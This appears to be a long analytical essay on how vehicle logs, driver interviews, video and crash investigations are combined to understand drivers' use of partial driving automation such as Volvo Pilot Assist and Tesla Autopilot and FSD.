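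Other drivers were uneasy about the steering. Pilot Assist corrected the car's position too often on roads that looked straight. Some drivers feared that it would not make the turn in bends, and switched it off until the road straightened. Keeping enough force on the wheel to register on the hand sensor also felt like more work than steering.

Drivers also complained about the gap the car left in front of it. In rush hour, other motorists kept moving into the gap, and each time the car braked to open a new one. Some drivers overrode the system or turned it off to avoid falling further back.

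The interviews also revealed a gap in the data. Drivers might leave the system off when oncoming traffic was heavy, because something could stray into their lane. The researchers had recorded speed limits, lane markings, wiper settings and much else, but not oncoming traffic, so two stretches of road that looked identical in the data could have felt very different to the driver.

### Where the interviews and logs did not match

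In interviews, drivers said they used the systems more on long journeys, which supports the finding about trip length. This support is weaker than it seems because the researchers wrote the questions after seeing the logs, and drivers who are asked about long and short trips will probably talk about them. The researchers also sorted the answers using categories from the log analysis.

The logs also showed that the heaviest users turned the systems on during short trips and on smaller roads, but no interviewee confirmed this. Several said they avoided using Pilot Assist on country roads, where poor lane markings made it jump between active and stand-by. With only 12 interviewees, the study may have missed the people who used it there. Or drivers may have described their usual practice and forgotten the exceptions, which the logs also record.

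The interviews and logs also differed on weather. Interviewees mentioned snow and dirty sensors, but the logs showed no substantial effect of bad weather. Both may be right, because the recording ran from April to October around Gothenburg, when there was little snow, while drivers could also recall past winters. The logs support only the conclusion that ordinary rain in the warmer months made little difference.

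The study also departed from its design in how it recruited interviewees. Instead of picking drivers to represent the groups, the researchers invited the whole fleet through a newsletter, accepted interested drivers who lived near Gothenburg, and then checked the logs to see how much the volunteers used the systems. By chance, the 12 covered every group, but people who answer such invitations may have stronger opinions than their colleagues.

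Orlovska and colleagues describe testing drivers' explanations against logs from the rest of the fleet, but they do not report how often an explanation held. They may have lacked the data to test the complaint about unwanted acceleration, since the paper's list of recorded conditions does not include the vehicle ahead. The complaint about bends would have been easier to check, using a map. If it applies across the fleet, drivers should switch Pilot Assist off more often before sharp bends than before gentle ones at the same speed.

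### What drivers thought the system was doing

Novakazi, Orlovska and colleagues (2020), in *Stepping over the Threshold*, used the same logs and interviews to study how well drivers understood the systems. They regrouped the 132 drivers by preference. Twenty-one favoured adaptive cruise control, 24 favoured Pilot Assist, 77 had no clear preference and ten used neither regularly.

Most drivers' level of use barely changed over seven months. Novakazi and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers form a view of the system early and then stop revising it. But a driver can use Pilot Assist on the same share of trips in April and October while watching the road less and less. In the American trials of the same system, drivers' attention and use of their hands changed within four weeks. The Swedish researchers did not film drivers, so their study is better at explaining when people use the system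 than how well they supervise it.

The paper also compares two drivers who took the same route home a few minutes apart. Both drove at 22 to 45 km/h where the limits were 50 to 80, so they were probably in the same congestion. One used the assistance and the other did not. Road, traffic and weather therefore cannot fully explain whether drivers use the assistance, but a single pair is not enough to show what else matters. The driver without assistance may have distrusted it, or may have been in a hurry that day.

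In the interviews, drivers reported a problem that matters more for safety. When Pilot Assist loses the lane, it goes to stand-by and stops steering, but speed control continues. A steering wheel symbol on the display changes from green to grey, which all 12 interviewees said was easy to miss, according to the paper. "I thought it was on and suddenly the car didn't follow the road," one said. Another looked up from the navigation screen to find the car between two lanes.

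The car's log records every change to stand-by but not whether the driver noticed. A driver may remember being surprised by one such change without knowing how many others they missed. Researchers who had both the log and interviews could find the stand-by periods in which nobody touched the wheel for several seconds, then ask drivers about a sample of them to estimate how often the change goes unnoticed.

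Some drivers also said they turned Pilot Assist on so that they could do something else, such as change a playlist or concentrate on a phone meeting, and turned it off when they finished. They saw this as a safety measure. Their accounts support the objection to the glance studies that some drivers switch the system on because they already intend to look away.

Novakazi and colleagues derive three types of driver from the interviews. The Sceptic neither trusts nor uses the system, the Conscious driver uses it where it works well, and the Enthusiast trusts it too much and uses it whenever possible. The types are useful as descriptions, but researchers cannot assign people to them from the logs alone, because someone who always uses Pilot Assist may overtrust it or drive only on motorways.

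The paper also attributes little or no understanding to the Sceptic, which seems unfair to some of the interviewees. One driver understood an important limit of the system and reasonably preferred to leave it off when it kept switching on and off, because it gave "a kind of false safety".

Novakazi and colleagues argue that drivers must have some bad experiences to learn the system's limits, and that designers should guide them through this. The interviews only weakly support the first claim, because bad experiences also made drivers give up. To test the argument, researchers would have to give some new users a guided introduction to the system's failures and compare them with new users who didn't get one.

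### Road tests, cameras and surveys side by side

The AAA Foundation studied 30 drivers who were new to partial automation. They took a road test on two interstates in Utah, then commuted in the same car for six to eight weeks while cameras filmed them. They filled in a survey every two weeks and repeated the road test at the end. The methods ran in parallel, so the surveys did not depend on what the cameras had recorded.

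On one randomly chosen day a week, the researchers told the drivers not to use the automation. The researchers could then compare automated driving with two kinds of manual driving. On ordinary days, drivers chose when to drive manually, and they tended to do so when traffic or roadworks made driving harder. On the days without automation, they drove the whole commute manually, including the easy stretches. To avoid bias, the people coding the video first covered the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on.

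| With the automation on, drivers showed | Compared with manual stretches on ordinary days | Compared with days without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | More | No significant difference |
| Texting | More | No significant difference |
| All activities unrelated to driving | More | No significant difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

The second comparison suggests that much of the increase in texting and fatigue came from when drivers chose to use the automation. With only the first comparison, researchers would have attributed the increase to the automation itself. But with 30 drivers, the study could have missed a moderate effect, so the right-hand column does not prove that automation makes no difference.

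The surveys seem to contradict that column, because drivers reported doing more unrelated things with the automation on. But they were probably comparing automated driving with their everyday manual driving, which was mostly in harder conditions. Researchers find the same increase in the video when they make that comparison. The drivers may therefore have described their behaviour correctly, but if they thought the automation had caused the increase, they may have been wrong.

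Drivers also said that they grew more comfortable letting their minds wander, which video could not confirm or refute.

The road tests included the Detection Response Task, in which slower button presses suggest a higher mental workload. The figures below show how much more slowly drivers responded with the automation on than in manual driving.

| Road | First test | After six to eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
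| Straight interstate | 45 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Winding mountain interstate | 48 milliseconds | 45 milliseconds |

The researchers conclude that drivers paid more attention to driving with the automation on, and that this effect wore off with practice on the easy road. Drivers may instead have needed effort to use the system, for instance to check the display, and found this easier over time. The button task cannot distinguish these explanations, and the recordings of brain activity showed no significant effect of automation. In the surveys, drivers said the automation reduced the stress of driving. This need not conflict with the slower responses, because a task can be both demanding and pleasant.

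Because the methods ran in parallel, all 30 drivers were eligible for the surveys, and they answered within weeks of the driving they described. But every driver got the same general questions, so nobody asked drivers why they did specific things, such as sending a particular text with the automation on.

### Asking after every drive

In a simulator, researchers can question drivers much sooner. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 people drove a virtual rural road in stretches of less than two minutes, overtaking slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h. In some stretches, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel and steered together. In others, the automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel firmly, and resumed afterwards. In every automated stretch, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so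 the driver had to intervene.

After each stretch, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, responsible, understood by the car and so on. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measurements such as reaction time or the number of takeovers. The data supported one of them, which was that drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed the wheel against each other more.

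A second link was statistically significant but in the opposite direction to the one expected, as drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. The paper suggests that people who react late make bigger corrections, which may feel more like control. The result could also be due to chance. If none of the 15 links existed and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would still be 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). After a standard correction for 15 tests, which lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0033, the finding about opposing forces (p = 0.001) would still be significant, but the finding about reaction time (p = 0.014) would not.

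The drivers' written answers after the experiment supported the finding on opposing forces, and they suggest why so many other predictions failed. Drivers wrote about particular moments, such as the car returning to its lane too early, but most of the measurements were averages or totals over the whole stretch, which one bad second would barely change. The small sample may also have hidden some links.

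Interpreting the answers was difficult too. Two people checked the drivers' comments for 57 factors and agreed on 38 of them, or 67%. Because each had marked more than four-fifths of the factors as present, chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, so Cohen's kappa was slightly negative (−0.20). The paper's preferred measure gave 0.54. Kappa is a harsh test here because the list came from factors that a coder had already found in the answers, but even 0.54 is modest. After discussing their differences, the two agreed on 47 factors.

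Drivers' accounts can describe how the automation felt to drive with, but would be poor evidence of how it worked. For example, drivers rated whether the car "understood" them, although the automation followed a fixed path and had no means of understanding anyone.

### When a record and an account disagree

A log and a driver's account can disagree even when both are correct. They may cover different periods, as with the Volvo drivers and snow, or use different comparisons, as with texting in Utah. Researchers should check for these two explanations first, because doing so requires no further evidence.

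If the log and the interview still conflict, which one is better evidence depends on the question. Suppose a driver says that Pilot Assist was steering when the car left its lane, but the log shows that it was in stand-by. The log is much better evidence of what the car was doing, but the driver is the only direct source on what he or she believed. Discarding the driver's account as mistaken would lose the most important fact, that the driver did not know the car had stopped steering.

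A driver may also give a reason that the record contradicts, such as braking for a car that does not appear in the data. The driver may have misremembered, but the data may also be incomplete. In the takeover clips that Wang and Zhou reviewed, vehicles visible on video were often missing from the logged data. Video of the road can show whether the car was there.

More often, the record fits several reasons and the driver names one of them. Bayes' rule shows how much the answer should count. In the earlier example, the probabilities after hard braking were 50% for a hazard, 25% for a planned exit and 25% for discomfort with how the car was driving. Suppose the driver then says it was discomfort, and that drivers asked on the same day give this answer 80% of the time when it is true, 10% when the real reason was an exit and 15% when it was a hazard. Suppose that months later, when memories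 have faded, the figures are 40%, 30% and 30%. All these numbers are invented.

| Reason | From the log alone | Driver says "discomfort" the same day | Driver says "discomfort" months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned exit | 25% | 8% | 23% |
| Discomfort | 25% | 67% | 31% |
| Hazard | 50% | 25% | 46% |

These figures come from the same calculation as before, starting from the log's percentages. The answer given promptly makes discomfort the most likely reason, while the late one hardly changes the estimate. The researcher should not simply replace the log's estimate with the driver's word in either case.

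The calculation requires an estimate of how reliable drivers' answers are, but no study described here has measured this for switch-offs. Researchers could estimate it by staging events with a known cause on a test track and asking drivers about them after an hour, a week and three months.

### Is the combination worth the trouble?

Everyone in the Volvo studies worked for Volvo. Orlovska and colleagues excluded anyone who had helped to develop the systems from the interviews, but the rest may still have known more about the systems than ordinary buyers, or been more loyal to the company. Customers may therefore use Pilot Assist on a different share of trips. But they probably miss the stand-by signal too, since even Volvo's own staff overlooked it.

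Two of the companion paper's four authors, including the lead author, were also affiliated with Volvo. The interviewees complained freely about the product, so they do not seem to have held back criticism out of politeness. They may have been less open about breaking the rules, such as by using a phone, with researchers who had ties to their employer.

The delay is harder to defend, because interviews held one to ten months after the driving could uncover lasting habits and opinions but not why a driver switched the system off on a particular occasion. Orlovska and colleagues had themselves listed slowness as a drawback of interview studies. Asking drivers a short question after selected trips, then interviewing them at greater length later, would fit the study's design and record the details while drivers still remember them.

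They also acknowledged that combining methods takes more specialists, since people who can analyse logs are not usually trained to interview, but argued that the logs save effort by showing which problems are common enough to investigate. That is plausible, and interviews are not the most time-consuming part of this kind of research. The 12 Volvo interviews took about 12 hours to conduct, plus transcription and analysis, while coding 297 hours of video in the AAA Foundation study took a team about a year and a half.

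Joining the two sources reduces drivers' privacy. Researchers can analyse a fleet's logs without knowing who the drivers are, but to interview someone about a trip they must link that person to a record of where the person went. The Volvo drivers consented, and the researchers kept their identities confidential and disguised the vehicle numbers on a published map. Consent is less straightforward when the company receiving the location data is also the driver's employer. Researchers could reduce the problem by letting drivers see their own trips first and delete any they would rather not discuss.

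Interviews help to address the problem of shared cars. The researchers could not tell from the recorders who was driving, and they list this among the study's main limitations. Nine of the 12 interviewees said that others drove the car at most 10% of the time, but one put it at up to 35%. An apparent change of habits in that car is therefore weaker evidence, because someone else may have been driving.

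In her doctoral thesis, *A Data-Driven Approach to Supporting Users' Adaptation to Smart In-Vehicle Systems*, Orlovska (2022) argues for relying more on vehicle data. She says these data give developers quick and reliable feedback, while drivers' own accounts are often incomplete because people can't clearly remember the conditions or connect their actions with what the car was doing. But she accepts that not every aspect of behaviour can be learned from vehicle data alone, and wants to combine vehicle data and drivers' accounts more effectively.

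Logs alone are enough to test whether a change works. Volvo could add a sound when Pilot Assist goes to stand-by in half of its cars, keep only the grey symbol in the other half, and compare how soon drivers start steering. But the idea of adding a sound comes from the interviews. The logs had recorded changes to stand-by for months without showing that drivers missed them.

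## Reconstructing the driver's part in a crash

Crash investigators also combine records with people's accounts, but they cannot choose their witnesses or have the drive repeated. The driver may be dead or facing criminal charges. Investigators can still find out a lot about what the driver did, as two American crashes show. In Katy, Texas, in 2026, a driver pressed the accelerator to the floor after turning on partial automation. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a driver did nothing while the automation steered him towards a concrete barrier.

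### Katy: a pedal press without a reason

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy that ends at a junction where all traffic must turn right. The car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, according to Fortune (2026).

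The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on 15 July, confirms part of what the driver said. He had engaged FSD (Supervised), which Tesla classes as a Level 2 system, but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator.

| Question | The board's preliminary answer |
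|---|---|
| Which system had the driver engaged? | FSD (Supervised) |
| What did he do before the crash? | Pressed the accelerator to 100% |
| How fast was the car going? | Over 70 mph, where the limit was 30 |
| Where did it go? | Straight through the junction, as a security camera showed |
| When did he press the pedal, and for how long? | Not given |
| Was FSD still steering? | Not given |
| Why did he press the pedal? | Not given |
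| What was the probable cause? | Not yet determined |

Some press reports went further. Notebookcheck's *Tesla driver fully pressed accelerator before crash, according to preliminary findings* named the system as Autopilot. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reported that the pedal press had "disabled" FSD. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the NTSB had found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash. Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the system "wasn't engaged", but the post it quotes says only that the driver overrode the system.

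Under the UN rules, overriding the speed control with the accelerator does not switch the system off, and Autopilot worked in a similar way in 2018. If FSD does too, it may have kept steering while the driver controlled the speed. Whether it was steering would have made little difference by the time the car reached the junction, because a right turn with a radius of 10 metres at 70 mph would take about ten times the grip of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

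Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, then press harder because the car isn't slowing down. That would fit Elluswamy's statement, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the driver still had the accelerator pressed after the crash. The statement would also fit a driver who sped up deliberately or had a seizure. According to the police report, he was not drunk, which makes drunkenness a less likely explanation but leaves the others open.

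More evidence could narrow down the possible explanations. The log might show whether the driver pressed the pedal suddenly or gradually, whether he had touched the brake, and whether FSD had just done something that alarmed him. Medical records could help investigators assess whether he had a seizure. The driver can describe what he was trying to do, but according to Notebookcheck he faces a manslaughter charge, which gives him a strong interest in how investigators interpret the crash. Tesla has an interest too, because the victim's family is suing it.

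The lawsuit claims in part that the automation failed to detect the end of the road and stop. The pedal press makes it harder to blame FSD, but it is still unclear whether FSD would have made the turn if the driver had not intervened, and whether a car that can detect the end of a road should allow full acceleration towards it.

### Mountain View: five kinds of evidence

*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (NTSB, 2020) covers the Mountain View crash, which the board took almost two years to investigate. On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work at Apple in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Where an exit lane split off to the left, the car steered into the triangle of unused road between the lanes and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver died in hospital.

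Tesla's own log, which investigators recovered from a memory card in the car, gave the sequence.

| Before impact | Distance to the barrier | What the log recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | Not given | Following another vehicle at 64–66 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | 171 metres | Autopilot steers left; no turning force from the driver |
| 3.9 seconds | 114 metres | No vehicle detected ahead; the car speeds up from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 |
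| Impact | 0 | 71 mph, with no braking or steering by the driver |

The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, because its designers had not built those functions to recognise this kind of barrier. The log showed what the car did and what the driver did with his hands and feet, but not where he was looking.

The driver's phone provided the best evidence of what he was doing. Diagnostic files showed that a game was the frontmost app when he crashed. In the last 11.5 minutes before the crash, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute. The board gives figures of 200 for online gaming and 250 for browsing the web, so the data rate alone would not have identified the game. The phone's files also showed that the game was in use during his commute on each of the four previous mornings, at times when Autopilot was on.

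Investigators asked the driver's wife, through the family's lawyer, whether she knew he played games on his phone. She said he loved to but never did so while driving. The phone records make her claim about driving hard to accept, though she may have believed it.

The driver's family and a friend also told investigators something they might not have thought to look for, that Autopilot had repeatedly steered towards the same barrier. Four days before the crash, he had texted the friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Investigators then searched 15 days of the car's log for his morning commutes and found two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time, he had steered back within two seconds. The log contained no satellite positions, so they worked out the location from his usual route and timing.

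One of the lines marking the triangle had faded, which helped to explain the car's behaviour. Tesla's engineers thought that Autopilot had briefly lost its lane or followed a stronger line on the left. Investigators drove the same stretch four days later with the sun in a similar position and could see the lines despite some glare. They never established exactly why the car turned.

The barrier's condition also helped to explain why he died. An earlier crash had crushed the metal cushion in front of the barrier, and nobody had replaced it. The driver in that crash had hit the working cushion at over 75 mph and survived. The board concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the cushion had been working.

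The board said the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and the driver did not respond because of distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It said the car's weak monitoring of the driver also contributed.

The investigation treated the Mountain View driver's inaction as a sign that he was not watching the road. Inaction alone is limited evidence of this, because 21 drivers in the Volvo test-track experiment hit an obstacle they were looking at. But the Mountain View driver had corrected the same error twice before, so he would probably have done so again if he had seen it happening. Together with the phone records, this makes distraction the most likely explanation, although investigators could not tell from the phone files whether he was holding the phone in the last seconds.

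The evidence that the driver relied too heavily on Autopilot is less direct. He knew about the fault and had complained about it. He may have trusted Autopilot everywhere else and lost track of where he was, or he may have expected to catch the next swerve as he had caught the others, but the board could not ask him.

### What "hands not detected" means

Tesla's log recorded no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the Mountain View crash. But the car detected hands with a torque sensor, which can miss a resting hand, as the NTSB acknowledges. The driver might have been holding a phone in both hands or resting one hand on the wheel.

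Researchers with cameras in the cabin can catch such errors, as they did in the NHTSA study of borrowed cars, but crash investigators usually have no video of the driver's hands. In the Mountain View crash, the log showed no force from the driver on the steering wheel for 34.4% of the time Autopilot was on, but the driver may have had their hands on the wheel for some of that time.

A lack of reminders is not good evidence of attention either. At the time, if a driver was following another car on a fast divided road, Autopilot gave its first reminder only after three minutes without detecting force on the wheel. The Mountain View driver received no reminders in the last 15 minutes of his drive, although the log showed several periods of more than ten seconds without force on the wheel.

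The opposite record, "hands detected", can also mislead. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Where there was video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands beforehand, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

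In a wider set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second. Some of them may have grabbed it only when they saw the crash coming, so this figure is weak evidence of how they had been supervising.

### What recorders store and what cars send

Most cars carry an event data recorder, usually in the unit that controls the airbags. It stores a short record when a crash is severe enough to trigger it. US rules specify 15 items that a recorder must store, including speed, accelerator position and braking in the five seconds before the crash, seat belt use, and airbag timing. The rules do not require carmakers to install a recorder, but 99.6% of new light vehicles in the 2017 model year had one that met them.

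When the NTSB reported on the Mountain View crash in 2020, the data items on an ordinary crash recorder did not include whether partial automation was on. Investigators recovered the recorder data from that crash and two others involving Autopilot, but had to use Tesla's separate log to find out what the automation was doing. Many other cars kept no comparable log. No commercial tool could read such logs, so investigators depended on the carmaker. An ordinary recorder would show an accelerator at 100%, but not whether the driver was overriding the automation.

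Tesla's cars also report many crashes to the company over the mobile network, but NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found gaps in this reporting. A car can report a crash only if it has a signal and its antenna survives, and Tesla receives data mainly when the crash fires an airbag, a seat belt tensioner or the device that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA found that Tesla had not learned of some crashes this way even though Autopilot was on, and concluded that the gaps leave Autopilot's true crash rate uncertain.

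Most other makers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report a crash, and then inspect the car or collect information by hand, so they probably miss even more crashes. A maker with better-connected cars may therefore appear to have more crashes because it learns of more of them. NHTSA says it looked at what happened in each crash rather than judging Tesla by comparing its crash numbers with those of other makers.

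### What makers must report

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required makers and operators to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or self-driving technology. It covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. Makers can report only the crashes they know about, so the reports have the same gaps as the makers' own data.

An earlier version of NHTSA's crash-reporting rules gave makers one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, and ten days to update the report. NHTSA streamlined these requirements in a version that took effect in June 2025, but kept the five-day deadline for crashes reportable only because a vehicle was towed or an airbag deployed. The older data need care because some makers had reported Level 2 systems as self-driving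 technology, or the reverse. NHTSA has been working with them to correct this.

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla crashes involving driver assistance for July 2026, the most in any month, including four fatal ones that the public had not connected with Autopilot or FSD. Without knowing the distance driven, we can't tell from this count whether the systems became more dangerous. Few such crashes get an investigation like the one in Mountain View. *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* (Emirates 24/7) reports that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 of Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was suspected.

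### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which ran from August 2021 to April 2024, covered many more crashes. The agency reviewed 956 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and sorted them as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 |
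| The driver seems to have cancelled the steering by accident | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 |
| The driver was using FSD Beta | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

The findings are based on the first three groups, 467 crashes in all. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes the other 489 as crashes that had too little data, were another vehicle's fault, happened without Autopilot in use, or were unrelated to the investigation. The 489 include the 75 crashes with FSD Beta, so the findings apply to Autopilot and not to FSD.

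For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. Among 135 crashes where they could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. Tesla had already recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

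The investigation provides strong evidence that drivers had time to act and did not. It cannot show how often this happens, because drivers who braked in time had no crash to report. The MIT study of "functional vigilance", by contrast, included only drivers who had avoided a crash every time, so it cannot show how drivers behave before one.

A car's log can show that the driver had taken over the steering when the driver may have believed that the car was still doing it. In the more detailed part of its review, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automated steering without realising it, while adaptive cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of these cars crashed less than five seconds later.

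### How counting rules change a crash rate

If an analyst counted only crashes in which automated steering was on at the moment of impact, none of the 55 would be included, but 43 would be if the analyst also counted crashes up to five seconds after it stopped. The cutoff matters in other crashes too, because in the collisions with emergency vehicles Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average.

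An invented fleet shows how much this can change a crash rate. Its drivers cover 100 million miles with the system on, all on motorways. They also drive 100 million miles manually on motorways and 200 million on other roads. The motorway crashes divide like this:

- 20 with the system on at impact
- 30 with the system off for up to 5 seconds
- 10 with the system off for between 5 and 30 seconds
- 50 with the system off for longer, or never on.

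Another 400 crashes happen on the other roads, all in manual driving. The table gives crashes per 10 million miles.

| The system counts as "on" if it was active | With the system | Manual, motorways only | Manual, all roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| At impact | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| In the last 5 seconds | 5.0 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| In the last 30 seconds | 6.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The system seems about eight times as safe as a human driver if we use the first rule and compare it with all manual driving. For the same cars, drivers and crashes, it seems 20% more dangerous if we use the 30-second rule and limit the comparison to motorways.

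The motorway comparison is fairer, for the same reasons that made glances hard to compare. The best time window between the system switching off and the crash is less obvious. A very short window leaves out drivers who grabbed the wheel too late, but a long one includes drivers who switched the system off normally, left the motorway and hit something 20 seconds later. Tesla's published safety figures have used five seconds, while the federal reporting order uses 30. Analysts could publish the rate for several windows to show whether the conclusion changes.

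A time window is not enough to classify a crash like the one in Katy, where the driver had engaged FSD but was overriding it by pressing the pedal. Such crashes need their own category, because counting them as FSD crashes without mentioning the pedal press would be misleading, and leaving them out would hide that the driver had been using FSD.

Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla usually publishes the miles driven per crash that sets off an airbag or similar device. If airbags deploy in 18 of every 100 police-recorded crashes, counting only those 18 makes the crash rate look 5.6 times lower than counting all 100. Tesla's figures can fairly be compared only with other cars' rates for crashes of the same severity.

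### Who gets to see the evidence

The public versions of federal crash reports omit much of what an outsider would need to reconstruct the driver's part, because a carmaker can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was within the system's intended conditions, and the description of what happened. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November that one of the two systems was on, but these redactions limit what the public can learn about the crashes.

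*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) has the same problem. It describes a crash that killed a man in another vehicle's path. "Engaged" might mean that the car steered across the median by itself, or that the driver was overriding the system, since the board uses the same word for FSD in Katy. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped, so readers cannot tell whether the drivers or the driver-assistance systems stopped them.

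Makers treat these details as confidential business information. When The Washington Post sued for Tesla's withheld entries, the company argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. Crash descriptions may also identify the people involved. These concerns are real, but they are stronger for some details than for others. A competitor could learn more from a list of crashes by software version than from a statement that the driver had pressed the accelerator, and NHTSA could remove names and exact locations.

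The argument for access to crash data is that outsiders need to check both the carmaker and the regulator. The NTSB called for a standard set of data that investigators could retrieve to assess these systems independently and distinguish the car's actions from the driver's. NHTSA preferred to leave recording standards to voluntary agreement until the industry settled on them.

NHTSA can see what manufacturers redact, which weakens the case for publishing everything. But its first Autopilot investigation ended in January 2017 without identifying a defect, and the board later criticised the investigation for not measuring how often drivers misused the system. Tesla's logs could have helped to measure this. When the board asked Tesla for any analysis of drivers' habits with Autopilot on, the company's lawyer replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits".
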